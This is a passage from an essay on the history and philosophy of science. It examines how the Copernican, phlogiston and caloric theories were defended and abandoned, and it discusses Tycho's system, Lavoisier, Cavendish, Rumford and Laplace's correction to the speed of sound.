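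Elliptical orbits do not strictly refute a resting Earth either. By Kuhn's clockwork argument, the predictions are the same if the Sun travels round the Earth in an ellipse and the planets travel round the Sun in ellipses. But this arrangement requires further coincidences. Under Kepler's third law, of 1619, the square of a planet's period is proportional to the cube of its average distance from the Sun. If the units are the year and the distance between the Earth and the Sun, Mars has a period of 1.88 and a distance of 1.52, and the square of the first and the cube of the second are both about 3.5. The Earth, with a period and distance of 1, fits the same law. A Copernican expects this because the Earth is a planet. In Tycho's system the Sun circles the Earth, so it is a coincidence that the Sun's orbit has the period and size that a planet's orbit in that place would have. After Newton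 explained all three of Kepler's laws with his law of gravitation, the claim that the Sun circles the much smaller Earth became very hard to defend.

### Aberration and parallax

Direct evidence of the Earth's motion came much later, when most astronomers already accepted it. In the 1720s the English astronomer James Bradley was looking for parallax when he found that stars shift over a year by up to about 20 arcseconds (sixtieths of an arcminute) from their average positions. This maximum is the same for all stars, whereas parallax would be larger for nearer stars and would reach its extremes at different times of the year. Bradley realised that he had to tilt his telescope slightly in the direction of the Earth's motion, much as someone walking through vertical rain tilts an umbrella forward. This effect is called stellar aberration. The Earth moves at about 30 kilometres a second and light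 at about 300,000, a ratio of 1 to 10,000, which corresponds to an angle of about 20 arcseconds. A defender of Tycho's system would have had to suppose that all the stars really make these small movements, in step with the Sun.

In 1838 the German astronomer Friedrich Bessel finally measured the parallax of a star, 61 Cygni, at about a third of an arcsecond. Tycho had thought it absurd that the stars could be 700 times as far away as Saturn. A star at that distance would shift by a total of about one arcminute over a year, roughly the smallest shift he could detect. 61 Cygni, one of the closest stars, is nearly a hundred times farther away than that.

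The Copernicans were right about the stars, but for almost three centuries they could not show it. In 1600 their claim that the stars were too distant to shift visibly looked like a typical ad hoc repair, because nobody could test it. Someone who judged the two sides only by whether they made such repairs would have had good reason to side with Tycho.

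## Phlogiston chemistry

In the mid-eighteenth century, most European chemists believed that things burn because they contain phlogiston, a substance that escapes in the flame. The German chemist Georg Ernst Stahl named it. He built on the work of Johann Joachim Becher, who thought matter consisted of water and three kinds of earth, one of them flammable. Astronomers had left Ptolemy's models almost unchanged for centuries, but chemists revised Stahl's theory so often that by 1790 its defenders agreed on little except that phlogiston existed.

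### What phlogiston explained

Stahl used phlogiston to connect three processes that look quite different. Charcoal burns and leaves almost nothing behind. A metal heated in air loses its shine and turns into a powder, which chemists called a calx and now call an oxide. If someone then heats the calx with charcoal, the metal comes back. Stahl thought that a metal was a compound of its calx and phlogiston, so that:

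- burning: fuel → residue + phlogiston
- calcination: metal → calx + phlogiston
- recovery: calx + phlogiston from charcoal → metal

Because charcoal burns almost completely, Stahl took it to be nearly pure phlogiston, which explained why it could turn a calx, the ash of a metal, back into metal. Other substances that burn should then do the same, and they did. *The development of problems within the phlogiston theories, 1766–1791* (Blumenthal and Ladyman, 2017) describes his demonstration with tin. Ash forms on the surface of melted tin, and stirring in a little oil, pitch or animal fat turns the ash back into tin.

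Burning sulphur yields an acid that does not burn, so Stahl reasoned that sulphur was this acid combined with phlogiston. In his best-known experiment, he combined the acid with powdered charcoal and got back sulphur. The theory also explained why a flame goes out in a closed vessel. Air was thought to hold only a limited amount of phlogiston, so once it was full, no more could escape from the fuel.

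Stahl was right to group burning with calcination, because in both a substance combines with oxygen, and recovering the metal with charcoal reverses the reaction. He was also right that something passes from one body to another, but he had the direction wrong, since oxygen enters wherever he thought phlogiston left. Blumenthal and Ladyman point out that his experiments showed a transfer but did not identify the substance transferred. Nobody had an adequate rival theory, so most chemists accepted that it was phlogiston.

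### The weight of a calx

A metal gains weight when it turns into a calx. The red calx of mercury, for example, contains one atom of mercury (atomic weight 200.6) for each atom of oxygen (16.0), so 100 parts of mercury by weight take up about 8 parts of oxygen and become about 108 parts of calx. Heating the calx more strongly drives off the oxygen and leaves 100 parts of mercury.

Both halves of this cycle conflict with Stahl's theory. If mercury loses phlogiston when it becomes a calx, the calx should weigh less than 100 parts, or exactly 100 if phlogiston has no weight. The calx should also need charcoal or another source of phlogiston to become metal again, but heat alone is enough.

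Chemists had long known that at least some metals gain weight when they are calcined. Stahl offered several explanations, including that a calx is denser than its metal and therefore heavier. But Robert Boyle had already found that calces are less dense, and packing the same matter more tightly would not add weight anyway. Boyle thought that particles of fire pass through the glass and lodge in the metal, but Stahl rejected this. Jean Rey had correctly argued in 1630 that the metal takes up air, but his book was little known, and Stahl maintained that air never combines with other substances. Defenders of phlogiston mostly left the problem out of their handbooks, according to Rodwell, a nineteenth-century writer whom Blumenthal and Ladyman cite.

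In 1764 the French chemist Chardenon proposed that phlogiston is inherently light, so a body becomes heavier when it loses some. In the mercury example, phlogiston would weigh −8 parts, and 100 − (−8) = 108. A suitable negative weight can account for any gain. A critic replied that every astronomer and physicist who believed in universal gravitation would oppose Chardenon.

In 1772 Louis-Bernard Guyton de Morveau, another French chemist, showed that metals in general gain weight on calcination, so chemists could no longer treat the gain as an oddity of a few metals. To save the theory, he suggested that phlogiston weighs less than the same volume of air and therefore buoys up the metal that contains it, as a cork buoys up a weight in water. This avoids negative weight, but the phlogiston would take up far too much space. To make 100 grams of mercury seem 8 grams lighter, it would have to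 displace more than 8 grams of air, which is nearly 7 litres, while the mercury itself takes up about 7 millilitres. Guyton's colleagues praised his measurements but did not adopt his explanation.

Pierre-Joseph Macquer, who wrote the leading chemistry textbook of the time, conceded in 1778 that none of these hypotheses was satisfactory. He accepted that a metal absorbs air when it becomes a calx, but held that it also loses phlogiston, which he now identified with the matter of light.

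Once chemists allowed that a metal absorbs something during calcination, its gain in weight no longer refuted the theory. Let p be the weight of the phlogiston that leaves 100 parts of mercury, and a the weight of what enters. The calx weighs 108 parts, so 100 − p + a = 108, and a = 8 + p. A chemist can give phlogiston any weight and choose a to fit. But this repair also weakened the case for phlogiston. Stahl had inferred its existence from evidence that something moves between bodies during calcination and recovery. If air was moving, that evidence no longer required phlogiston.

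### Phlogiston and the new gases

Meanwhile, British chemists were learning to collect and compare gases, which they called airs. In 1766 Henry Cavendish reported that several metals give off an inflammable gas, now called hydrogen, when they dissolve in dilute acid. The gas seemed much the same whichever metal he used, and he estimated that it was 7 to 11 times lighter than common air. He concluded that the acid drives phlogiston out of the metal and that the phlogiston forms the gas. This was a natural conclusion for someone who believed that all metals share an inflammable ingredient, and it suggested that chemists might at last be able to collect phlogiston.

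Identifying phlogiston with hydrogen also created difficulties. Hydrogen has some weight, so a metal that lost it should weigh less. Stahl had thought that air full of phlogiston puts out flames, but hydrogen burns. If sulphur is an acid combined with phlogiston, then combining hydrogen with that acid should make sulphur. Blumenthal and Ladyman note that Cavendish reported no attempt to test this.

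Joseph Priestley discovered more new gases than anyone else in these years. In 1772 he used a burning lens to heat lead and tin in air confined over water. The air shrank, and he inferred that phlogiston from the metal had saturated it. Two years later he heated red lead, a calx of lead, and it gave off gas and a little water. He immediately realised that these must explain why the calx weighed more than the metal. Priestley had direct evidence that something other than phlogiston moves in and out of metals, but he still thought that metals also contain phlogiston.

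Priestley then used a burning lens to heat mercury calx in a glass vial that he had filled with mercury to keep out air. The calx turned into mercury and gave off oxygen, which, unlike carbon dioxide, water did not absorb. The Swedish chemist Carl Wilhelm Scheele had made oxygen independently but did not publish until 1777. Priestley's tests suggested that the gas could take up more phlogiston than common air, so he reasoned that it must have contained less to begin with and called it dephlogisticated air.

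Blumenthal and Ladyman observe that the name "dephlogisticated air" did not suit the experiment in which Priestley first made the gas. The vial contained no ordinary air that could have lost phlogiston. It also contained no charcoal, so Priestley had no obvious source for the phlogiston that would turn the calx into metal. He did not address this. Over the following years he gave several incompatible accounts of the gas's composition, including nitric acid and earth, then mostly earth, and later water and a "principle of acidity".

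### The composition of water

For a short time the evidence seemed to favour phlogiston. In 1782 the Irish chemist Richard Kirwan argued that hydrogen is phlogiston. If he was right, a calx heated in hydrogen should absorb the gas and become metal. Priestley tried this with lead calx in 1783, in a vessel standing over water. The calx turned into lead and nearly all the hydrogen disappeared. Hasok Chang reports in *The Hidden History of Phlogiston* that Alan Musgrave, applying Lakatos's criterion, counts this as the phlogiston programme's last striking confirmation of a prediction.

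The hydrogen had actually combined with oxygen from the calx to form water, rather than going into the lead. Priestley had not noticed the water because his vessel stood over water. In 1781 Cavendish had exploded hydrogen with oxygen and found that they formed water, with no loss of weight. His assistant, Charles Blagden, told Antoine Lavoisier about this in June 1783. Lavoisier, a French chemist who had been working for a decade on a theory without phlogiston, realized that the same reaction explained Priestley's result. When Priestley repeated the experiment over mercury, he found the water.

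Weighing the metal would have exposed the mistake. About 1 part of hydrogen by weight turns 108 parts of mercury calx into metal. If the calx absorbed the hydrogen, the metal would weigh 109 parts, but the reaction gives 100 parts of mercury and 9 of water.

Scheele had made a similar mistake. He burned hydrogen in air confined over water, saw the air shrink by a fifth, and did not find the water that the reaction had produced. He concluded that hydrogen and oxygen had formed heat, which had escaped through the glass. He used the same idea to explain how mercury is recovered from its calx. In his account, heat passes in through the glass, the calx takes phlogiston from it, and the oxygen is left behind. A later critic, Johann Leonhardi, objected that neither phlogiston nor oxygen can pass through glass, so it was hard to believe that a compound of the two could. He added that closed vessels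 do not change in weight when something burns inside them. Lavoisier had also missed the water. According to Chang, Lavoisier burned hydrogen several times between 1777 and 1782, looking for an acid because he thought that oxygen made things acidic.

Cavendish did not conclude that water is a compound of the two gases. In 1784 he proposed that oxygen is water deprived of phlogiston, and that hydrogen is probably water combined with phlogiston. When the gases explode, the phlogiston passes from one to the other and leaves only water. Write E for the earthy part of a metal, φ for phlogiston, and W and w for two quantities of water. In the mercury example, his theory then gives:

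| Substance | Cavendish's account | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Mercury | E + φ | 100 |
| Oxygen | W − φ | 8 |
| Mercury calx | E + W | 108 |
| Hydrogen | w + φ | 1 |
| Water formed from the two gases | W + w | 9 |

Adding the first two rows gives the third, so the theory accounts for the gain in weight. In reverse, the same sum explains why mercury calx needs no charcoal, since the phlogiston comes from the water in the calx. Hydrogen and calx add up to mercury and water, as in Priestley's experiment. The weight of phlogiston cancels out in each of these reactions, so weighing the materials cannot show that phlogiston is absent.

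Cavendish wrote that adding oxygen to a body comes to the same thing as removing its phlogiston and adding water, so it would be very hard to decide by experiment between his theory and Lavoisier's. He kept phlogiston because he thought it explained the phenomena at least as well.

Chang considers this version free of contradictions, and he seems to be right for metals, water and the two gases. Acids are more of a problem. In 1785 Cavendish passed electric sparks through a mixture of oxygen and nitrogen and obtained nitric acid. He regarded nitrogen as nitric acid combined with phlogiston, so by the rule he used for metals, the oxygen should remove the phlogiston and leave acid and extra water. But he gave a second explanation, in which nitrogen unites with oxygen and no water forms. Blumenthal and Ladyman argue that his theories as a whole give phlogiston four different roles, which no single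 rule can cover.

Two of these roles seem to depend on how much water the acids contain. Cavendish could not have learned this from his experiments, because water was always present in them. To that extent, the fault in his theory is that it conflicts with experiments he never did. But his two explanations of the nitric acid do disagree with each other, and both use oxygen in a reaction where his account of acids gives it no separate role. He did not publish another version. In 1787 Kirwan told Guyton that Cavendish had given up phlogiston, although Cavendish never announced it.

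### A theory for every chemist

Kirwan's version was simpler in one respect, because it identified phlogiston with hydrogen alone. He accepted that metals absorb oxygen when they become calces. He thought the oxygen combined with the phlogiston inside the metal to form carbon dioxide, then called fixed air. This explained the gain in weight and fitted many experiments in which heated calces had given off carbon dioxide.

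Kirwan's view that metal calces contain carbon dioxide did not fit mercury calx, which gives off oxygen. He treated mercury calx and red lead as exceptions. He also held that hydrogen and oxygen form water at high temperatures and carbon dioxide at lower ones. Cavendish replied in 1784 that the carbon dioxide in calces is an impurity absorbed from the fire or the atmosphere. Kirwan answered that the atmosphere contains too little of it, and that using open or closed vessels makes no important difference. Lavoisier's allies later used some of Cavendish's objections in replying to Kirwan.

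Priestley, who defended phlogiston until his death in 1804, accepted Cavendish's account of hydrogen but not of oxygen. He held that oxygen was water combined with a principle of acidity, which nobody could isolate. When he exploded hydrogen and oxygen together, he often found some nitric acid as well as water, and he explained the acid as a compound of phlogiston and this principle of acidity. Cavendish had already shown that the acid came from traces of nitrogen, and that no acid formed if there was more hydrogen than the oxygen could react with.

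Priestley maintained that his gases were extremely pure. When exploding them produced only water, he suggested that the acid had evaporated and escaped. In some of his explanations phlogiston and the acid principle passed through glass, and in others the glass held them in. Blumenthal and Ladyman conclude that he could have defended these views indefinitely against almost any experiment, and that this is why no other leading phlogistonist could test or build on them.

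By about 1790, the main accounts compared as follows.

| | Hydrogen | Oxygen | What a metal's calx contains besides earth | How water forms from the gases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cavendish | Water + phlogiston | Water − phlogiston | Water | It was already in both gases |
| Kirwan | Phlogiston | A gas rich in fire | Usually carbon dioxide | The gases combine at high temperature |
| Priestley | Water + phlogiston | Water + acid principle | Water or carbon dioxide, depending on the paper | It was already in both gases |
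| Lavoisier | A simple substance | A simple substance | Oxygen | The gases combine |

Giovanni Scopoli rejected the idea that phlogiston is hydrogen, because metals release no hydrogen when they calcine and because hydrogen does not turn sulphuric acid into sulphur. In Germany, Friedrich Gren tried to restore Stahl's original theory. He denied that solids can contain gases and revived the claim that phlogiston has negative weight, but dropped that claim in 1790 after the physicist Mayer objected. Meanwhile, Sigismund Hermbstädt repeatedly produced oxygen from mercury calx, which Gren's theory ruled out.

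Blumenthal and Ladyman find that the versions multiplied fastest from 1784 onwards. Each either met a problem its author could not solve or included claims that other phlogistonists would not accept. By then, the repairs had changed the core claim. Stahl had said that a metal loses its phlogiston on calcination, but in the versions of Cavendish, Kirwan and Priestley the phlogiston stays in the calx as part of something else, so it could no longer be the substance that escapes in a flame. Blumenthal and Ladyman judge that these theories still reliably shared only the word "phlogiston".

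### Why chemists changed their minds

Lavoisier's first important evidence came from experiments, published in 1774, showing that a metal calcined in a closed vessel gains about as much weight as the air in the vessel loses. If Boyle's particles of fire had entered through the glass, the metal would have gained weight without the air losing any. By 1778 Lavoisier had concluded that calces very probably always contain oxygen, and had distinguished this gas from carbon dioxide and from the gas left after calcination.

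He could then explain how metals are recovered from their calxes without phlogiston. Charcoal combines with the oxygen in the calx to form carbon dioxide, leaving the metal. For example, 108 parts of mercury calx and 3 of carbon give 100 of mercury and 11 of carbon dioxide. Without charcoal, the calx gives off oxygen. A little carbon in a calx would therefore make it yield carbon dioxide, which Kirwan had thought was a normal ingredient of calxes.

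Lavoisier still had no good explanation of why metals give off hydrogen when they dissolve in acid. Phlogistonists did, because they thought the metals contained hydrogen. The chemist Claude-Louis Berthollet wrote to Guyton in May 1785 that he had defended phlogiston for as long as Lavoisier could not explain the formation of hydrogen and was wrong about nitric acid. The composition of water explained the hydrogen, because the metal takes oxygen from the water in the acid and leaves hydrogen behind. Cavendish's experiments with sparks soon helped with nitric acid by showing that making it requires both oxygen and nitrogen.

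In 1787 Lavoisier, Guyton, Berthollet and Fourcroy published a new system of chemical names, in which a compound's name states its ingredients. Chemists could weigh nearly all the ingredients listed in Lavoisier's 1789 textbook, and could often separate a compound and put it together again. Phlogistonists could not do this with phlogiston. Some identified it with hydrogen, which they could collect, but nobody managed to extract hydrogen from most of the substances that were supposed to contain phlogiston.

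In *Theory comparison and choice in chemistry, 1766–1791*, Blumenthal and Ladyman (2018) compare the theories subject by subject as they stood in 1790 and 1791, including on calcination, water, acids and the various gases. They find that the comparison overwhelmingly favoured Lavoisier, though it would have been much less clear earlier. They put the turning point in 1785 and find that many chemists changed sides over roughly the next ten years, for different reasons and with different amounts of information.

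Kirwan was one of them. In 1791 he admitted in two letters that he could not show by any clear experiment that hydrogen and oxygen form carbon dioxide. Without such an experiment, he could not show that metals contain hydrogen. He mentioned Berthollet's criticism of Priestley, an article by Guyton on gases, and a large and careful new experiment on the formation of water. He wrote "Enfin je mets bas les armes" ("At last I lay down my arms") and abandoned phlogiston.

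### Lavoisier's errors

Lavoisier was wrong about several important things, including acids. He thought that oxygen makes acids acidic, and named it from Greek words for "acid" and "producer". This was a reasonable generalisation, since several acids were found to contain oxygen, and in some cases more oxygen made a stronger acid. But hydrochloric acid contains none. Lavoisier was so confident that chemists would eventually find oxygen in it that he listed the "muriatic radical", the substance supposedly left once the oxygen was removed, in his table of simple substances. His followers took chlorine to be a compound of hydrochloric acid and oxygen. Water contains a great deal of oxygen but is not an acid, and by 1789 Berthollet had found that prussic acid almost certainly contained no oxygen.

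Lavoisier's account of burning also had exceptions. He thought the heat of a fire came from oxygen gas, which contained it as a weightless fluid called caloric. But gunpowder burns without oxygen gas, and by 1790 chemists knew that many substances burn in chlorine. Chang complains that historians list phlogiston's failures at length but excuse Lavoisier's in a sentence.

His complaint is fair, but some errors damaged their theories more than others. In 1789 Berthollet proposed defining acids as substances that combine with bases to form salts, whether or not they contain oxygen. Chemists could accept this definition without changing Lavoisier's account of metals, calces and water. Kirwan could not make a similar correction, because his theory of metals depended on finding hydrogen in them.

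### Did chemists give up phlogiston too early?

In Chang's view, no standard philosophical account explains why chemists should have preferred Lavoisier's theory. He considers Musgrave's account the best, but asks which new predictions Lavoisier made after 1783. Musgrave cites the correct prediction that iron left in water should rust and release hydrogen. Cavendish's theory predicts the same result, because iron that gave its phlogiston to water would become a calx and turn the water into hydrogen. And Lavoisier had adopted his account of water only after Cavendish's unexpected result, so it began as an ad hoc repair. Chang also rejects the argument that phlogistonists discredited themselves by disagreeing, since disagreement does not show that any particular version was unreasonable.

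Chang then questions whether the sudden conversion that philosophers try to explain ever happened. He lists 24 chemists and other scientists who he says still resisted Lavoisier or remained undecided after Lavoisier's textbook appeared in 1789. Three of them, Torbern Bergman, Macquer and Scheele, had died by 1786, but his general point holds. Blumenthal and Ladyman also find no moment when the profession agreed, but they disagree with Chang about whether those who changed sides had good evidence for doing so.

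Chang went further in *Is Water H2O?* (2012), where he argued that chemists abandoned phlogiston too early and that someone should now develop its lost potential. He suggested, for example, that phlogiston could be understood as electrons. When an electric current splits water, water molecules at the negative electrode take up electrons and release hydrogen. Chang proposed that this vindicates Cavendish, who thought hydrogen was water plus phlogiston. Blumenthal and Ladyman reply that the reaction also produces hydroxide ions, which Chang sets aside as a by-product although they make up more than 90% of the products by weight.

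They also object that the experiment Chang asks for has already taken place, because able chemists spent a quarter of a century developing rival versions of phlogiston and criticising one another's work, and the versions became less successful as evidence accumulated. I think this is the stronger argument about the chemistry of the 1780s, though it cannot show that nobody would ever have found a better version. Chang is right that the evidence did not favour either Lavoisier or Cavendish on their predictions about iron and water. The case for Lavoisier depended on his theory's ability to explain a wider range of substances with the same few ingredients.

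Ladyman nevertheless argued, in a 2011 article on structural realism, that Stahl's phlogiston theory was to some extent right about the causal structure of the world. Structural realism is the view that successful theories may correctly describe the relations between things even when they are wrong about the things themselves. Burning and calcination are the same kind of process, and recovering the original material reverses them. Lavoisier kept these relations but replaced phlogiston with oxygen. A chemist in 1760 would have had great difficulty telling which part of the theory would last, because the same experiments with tin and sulphur supported both the relations and the existence of phlogiston.

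## The caloric theory of heat

Lavoisier rejected phlogiston but kept another weightless fluid, caloric, to explain heat. Physicists and chemists used the caloric theory from the 1780s until about 1850. Pierre-Simon Laplace, a French mathematician who had worked with Lavoisier, used it to correct Newton's calculation of the speed of sound, which was off by almost a fifth. Laplace's result was close to the true value, even though the theory was wrong about what heat is and the best-known experiments against it had been done years earlier.

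### Heat as a fluid

*A frame-theoretic analysis of two rival conceptions of heat* (Votsis and Schurz, 2012) describes Lavoisier's version of the theory, which was the most influential. In this version, caloric consists of particles that repel one another but are attracted to ordinary matter. It flows from warmer bodies to colder ones, and its total quantity never changes.

A body that takes in caloric expands because the added particles push one another apart. Melting is harder to explain because ice gets no warmer as it melts, even though melting a gram of it takes as much heat as warming a gram of water by about 80 °C. Joseph Black, a Scottish chemist, concluded that this heat becomes latent, meaning that it combines with the particles of water and no longer affects a thermometer. The water gives it back on freezing. Caloric could therefore be either free or latent, and only free caloric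 raised a body's temperature.

If caloric is conserved, the surroundings of a hot body must gain whatever caloric the body loses. Chemists used this to measure specific heat, the amount of heat that warms a given weight of a substance by one degree. The specific heat of iron is about 0.11 times that of water. If someone drops 100 grams of iron at 100 °C into 100 grams of water at 0 °C, the water gains the heat the iron loses, so the final temperature T satisfies 0.11 × (100 − T) = T, and T is about 10 °C.

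Modern physics gives the same answer, because heat is conserved when bodies only exchange it and do no work. More precise experiments of this kind would not have exposed the error. Finn (1964) reports in *Laplace and the Speed of Sound* that Lavoisier and Laplace themselves pointed out that the nature of heat mattered little to such measurements.

### Rumford's cannon and Davy's ice

Friction was the obvious difficulty, since two cold bodies get hot when rubbed together. Supporters of the theory, called calorists, answered that rubbing or crushing a body reduces its capacity for caloric, so some of it escapes and warms whatever is nearby.

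Benjamin Thompson, an American-born soldier and inventor who became Count Rumford, supervised the boring of cannon at the Munich arsenal. He noticed that the borer cut off brass chips hotter than boiling water. Calorists explained the heat by saying that boring changed the metal's capacity for heat, and Rumford tested this first in *An Inquiry concerning the Source of the Heat* (1798). He heated equal weights of the chips and of thin slips sawn from the same metal to 210 °F, then put each into the same amount of water at 59.5 °F. Both warmed the water to 63 °F, so boring had not changed the metal's capacity for heat.

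For his main experiments, Rumford made a hollow brass cylinder weighing 113 pounds. Horses turned it 32 times a minute while a screw pressed a blunt steel borer against its bottom with a force of about 10,000 pounds. In half an hour the cylinder's temperature rose from 60 to 130 °F, and the borer scraped off 837 grains of metal dust, only 1/948 of the cylinder's weight. He calculated that if the heat had come from the dust, the dust must have given off enough to cool itself by 66,360 °F. That is about half the heat released by burning the same weight of coal.

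Rumford repeated the experiment several times and saw no sign that the metal was running out of heat. Keeping air out of the bore made no difference. He then surrounded the cylinder with almost 19 pounds of cold water in a wooden box, and after two and a half hours the water boiled. He concluded that heat is a kind of motion, because an isolated body could not keep supplying a material substance without limit.

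Calorists had some reasonable replies. Nobody knew how much caloric a body contains in total, so a few hours of boring could not show that the supply was unlimited. Rumford's test of the chips was also less decisive than he thought. It counted against calorists who held that heat escapes only when a body's capacity for heat falls. But Lavoisier's latent caloric was part of a body's substance, and some of it might escape without changing the capacity of what remained. The reply that the caloric came from the surroundings was much less reasonable, because they were colder than the cylinder and caloric was supposed to flow from hot to cold.

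Rumford also tried to weigh heat. In *An Inquiry Concerning the Weight Ascribed to Heat* (1799), he describes sealing water in one flask and alcohol in another, balancing them in a warm room, and leaving them in a cold one for two days. The water froze, losing its latent heat, and its flask seemed to gain about one part in 36,000 in weight. He suspected moisture on the glass or air currents around flasks that were not quite at room temperature. When he put thermometers in the flasks to make sure they had reached room temperature, the difference disappeared. He says he would have noticed a change of one part in a million.

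Rumford inferred that heat, if it is a substance, must be too thin to weigh. This was consistent with Lavoisier's version of the theory, in which caloric was already weightless. Lavoisier therefore did not have to adjust anything, whereas Guyton and Chardenon had adjusted the properties of phlogiston to fit a gain in weight they already knew about. Physicists of the time also treated electricity as a weightless fluid, so the idea of a weightless substance was not strange.

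In 1799 the English chemist Humphry Davy reported that he had melted two pieces of ice by rubbing them together. Water has about twice the specific heat of ice, so the heat that melted the ice could not have come from a fall in heat capacity. But the experiment was probably flawed, because ice slides on ice with very little friction. If Davy pressed the pieces together with the weight of a kilogram and rubbed them at half a metre a second, five minutes of friction would have melted about a quarter of a gram. Most of the heat must have come from warmer surroundings, as a calorist could have objected at the time.

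Votsis and Schurz think these experiments failed to overturn the caloric theory because the rival theory, that heat is motion, was still largely undeveloped. Its supporters could not yet say how much heat a given amount of motion produces, and they had no comparable account of specific and latent heat. The calorists were in much the same position as Dorling's physicist, who kept most of his confidence in Newton because he knew of no plausible alternative.

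### The speed of sound

Sound travels through air as compressions and expansions. Its speed is √(E/ρ), where ρ is the density of the air and E is its stiffness, or how steeply the pressure rises when the air is compressed. Newton assumed in effect that the temperature stays the same, so that halving the volume doubles the pressure and E equals the pressure p. At 0 °C this gives a speed of 280 metres a second, but the measured speed is 331.

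Newton calculated the speed of sound as 979 feet a second, while the best measurements gave 1,142. He proposed that the particles of air take up a tenth of the distance between their centres and that sound crosses them instantly, which raised his figure to 1,088. He attributed the remaining gap to water vapour. Later physicists dismissed these ad hoc adjustments but had no better explanation. In 1759 the mathematician Leonhard Euler admitted that nobody had found the cause of the discrepancy.

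By 1802 Laplace had found why sound travels faster than Newton calculated. Compression heats air, and in a sound wave the compressions and expansions follow each other too quickly for the heat to escape. The warmed air pushes back harder than Newton had assumed, which speeds up the sound. Calorists could readily explain the heating by supposing that compression turns latent caloric into free caloric.

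In 1816 Laplace stated the exact correction: Newton's speed must be multiplied by the square root of the ratio of two specific heats. One is the specific heat at constant pressure, Cp, when the air is free to expand as it warms. The other is the specific heat at constant volume, Cv. A modern derivation, which Finn gives, takes a quantity of air that obeys pV = Rθ, where V is its volume, θ its absolute temperature and R a constant. For small changes, the heat it takes in is

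dQ = a dV + b dp,

where a and b depend on the state of the air.

1. If the air warms by dθ at constant pressure, V grows by (R/p) dθ, so Cp = aR/p.
2. If it warms by dθ at constant volume, p grows by (R/V) dθ, so Cv = bR/V.
3. In a sound wave no heat enters or leaves. Then dQ = 0, and dp/dV = −a/b = −(Cp/Cv)(p/V).
4. The stiffness is E = −V dp/dV = p × Cp/Cv, where Newton had just p.

For air, Cp/Cv is about 1.4. The square root of 1.4 is 1.183, and 280 × 1.183 = 331, the measured speed.

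A false theory could yield this result because the derivation requires only that the air neither gains nor loses heat during a vibration. A calorist would say that the caloric stays in the air. The two theories disagree about why Cp is larger than Cv. On the caloric theory, some of the heat becomes latent when the air expands, while on the modern theory, the extra heat supplies the energy for the work the expanding air does on its surroundings. But anyone who measures the ratio can put it into the formula without knowing why Cp is larger.

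### Delaroche and Bérard's error

To test Laplace's explanation, someone had to measure the ratio, or the heating itself, without using the speed of sound. Siméon Denis Poisson, another French mathematician, had calculated that compressing air by 1/116 of its volume warms it by one degree, but he did so by assuming Laplace was right and working backwards from the speed of sound.

In 1813 François Delaroche and Jacques-Étienne Bérard won a prize from the French Academy of Sciences for measuring the specific heats of gases. They heated each gas and passed it at constant pressure through a calorimeter, which measured the heat it gave off. They also made a single measurement on air at 1.36 times the usual pressure and found it gave off 24% more heat than the same volume of air at the usual pressure. The true figure is about 36%, matching the increase in density.

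Their result implied that a gram of air has a lower specific heat when it is compressed, as many calorists would have expected. If dense air has less room for caloric, compression should drive some out and the air should get hot. The measurement was wrong by less than 10%, but it seemed to confirm this false explanation of why compression heats air.

Laplace used the result in 1816 to calculate the speed of sound. He assumed that the measured specific heats were proportional to the total caloric in the air, and reasoned that raising the pressure by 36% at constant volume takes 24% more caloric, while letting the air expand by 36% at constant pressure takes 36% more. The ratio of the specific heats was therefore 36/24, or 1.5. With the correct measurement he would have got 36/36, or 1, and no correction to Newton's speed.

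Five years later Laplace had a new theory, in which each molecule holds a quantity of caloric, c, and the pressure is proportional to c². This made air twice as stiff as in Newton's theory, and the predicted speed of sound was far too high, so he supposed that some of the heat escapes during each vibration after all. A year later he decided that none escapes and that the excess heat becomes latent. Finn shows how Laplace could have fitted this version, too, to Delaroche and Bérard's number. The table gives the results in metres per second.

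| Year | Source of the correction | Newton's stiffness multiplied by | Calculated speed | Measured speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1816 | Delaroche and Bérard, with caloric proportional to specific heat | 1.5 | 345.4 | 337.2 |
| 1821 | Pressure proportional to c², before any heat escapes | 2 | about 399 | 337.2 |
| 1822 | The same, with some heat becoming latent | 1.6 | about 357 | 337.2 |
| 1823 | Direct measurement of Cp/Cv | 1.3748 | 337.1 | 340.9 |

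(Laplace printed only the speeds for 1816 and 1823. The other two follow from his formulas and his value of 282.4 for Newton's speed. The 1823 figures are for warmer air.)

The calculation of 1823 was much better evidence, because the ratio came from an experiment by Joseph Louis Gay-Lussac and Jean-Joseph Welter that did not involve sound. They apparently used a method devised by Nicolas Clément and Charles Desormes. The experimenter slightly lowers the pressure in a glass vessel, then opens a valve just long enough for outside air to rush in. The incoming air compresses and heats the air already inside, and the pressure drops as that air cools again. If the pressure is 10 millimetres below atmospheric pressure at the start and 2.7 below it at the end, the ratio is 10/(10 − 2.7), or about 1.37. This gave Laplace a speed of sound within about 1% of the measured one, and the calculation required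 almost no assumptions about the nature of heat.

But Laplace also saw the new ratio as support for his theory of caloric. He used the theory and the ratio to calculate that air in Delaroche and Bérard's experiment should give off 24.9% more heat at the higher pressure. They had measured 24%, so he considered this a good confirmation. An accurate measurement, of about 36%, would have contradicted his result.

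Matching the measured speed of sound could not show which theory of heat was right, because someone with a rival theory could match it too. In 1830 John Herapath, an English physicist who thought heat was the motion of particles, multiplied Newton's value for the stiffness of air by the square root of 2, or 1.414. Finn points out that this came closer to the measured speed than Laplace's result, but only because 1.414 happens to be closer to the true ratio of specific heats than Gay-Lussac and Welter's value was.

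### Carnot, Joule and Clausius

Sadi Carnot, a French military engineer, used the caloric theory in 1824 to find how much work a steam engine can get from a given amount of heat. The essay *Counting Caloric* describes how he compared the engine to a waterwheel, whose power depends on the quantity of water and the height of its fall. In his account, caloric falls from the engine's hot furnace to its cold condenser, and the power depends on the quantity of caloric and the difference in temperature. Carnot assumed that all the caloric leaving the furnace reaches the condenser, just as all the water reaches the bottom.

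Carnot then argued that no engine can get more work from the same heat than a reversible one, which can also run backwards, using work to return the heat to the furnace. Suppose a reversible engine gets 20 units of work from 100 units of heat, and a better engine gets 30 from the same heat between the same temperatures. The better engine could use 20 of its 30 units to run the reversible one backwards, which would return all 100 units of heat to the furnace. The remaining 10 units of work would have come from nothing, which Carnot considered impossible.

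His conclusion is correct, but an engine does not deliver all its heat to the condenser. The English physicist James Joule showed in the 1840s that work and heat can be converted into each other at a fixed rate. In his best-known experiment, falling weights turned a paddle wheel in an insulated copper vessel of water. Two weights of about 29 pounds each fell a little over five feet, and after twenty falls the water had warmed by just over half a degree Fahrenheit. In 1850 he concluded that warming a pound of water by 1 °F takes 772 foot-pounds of work, the work that a one-pound weight does in falling 772 feet. The modern value is about 778.

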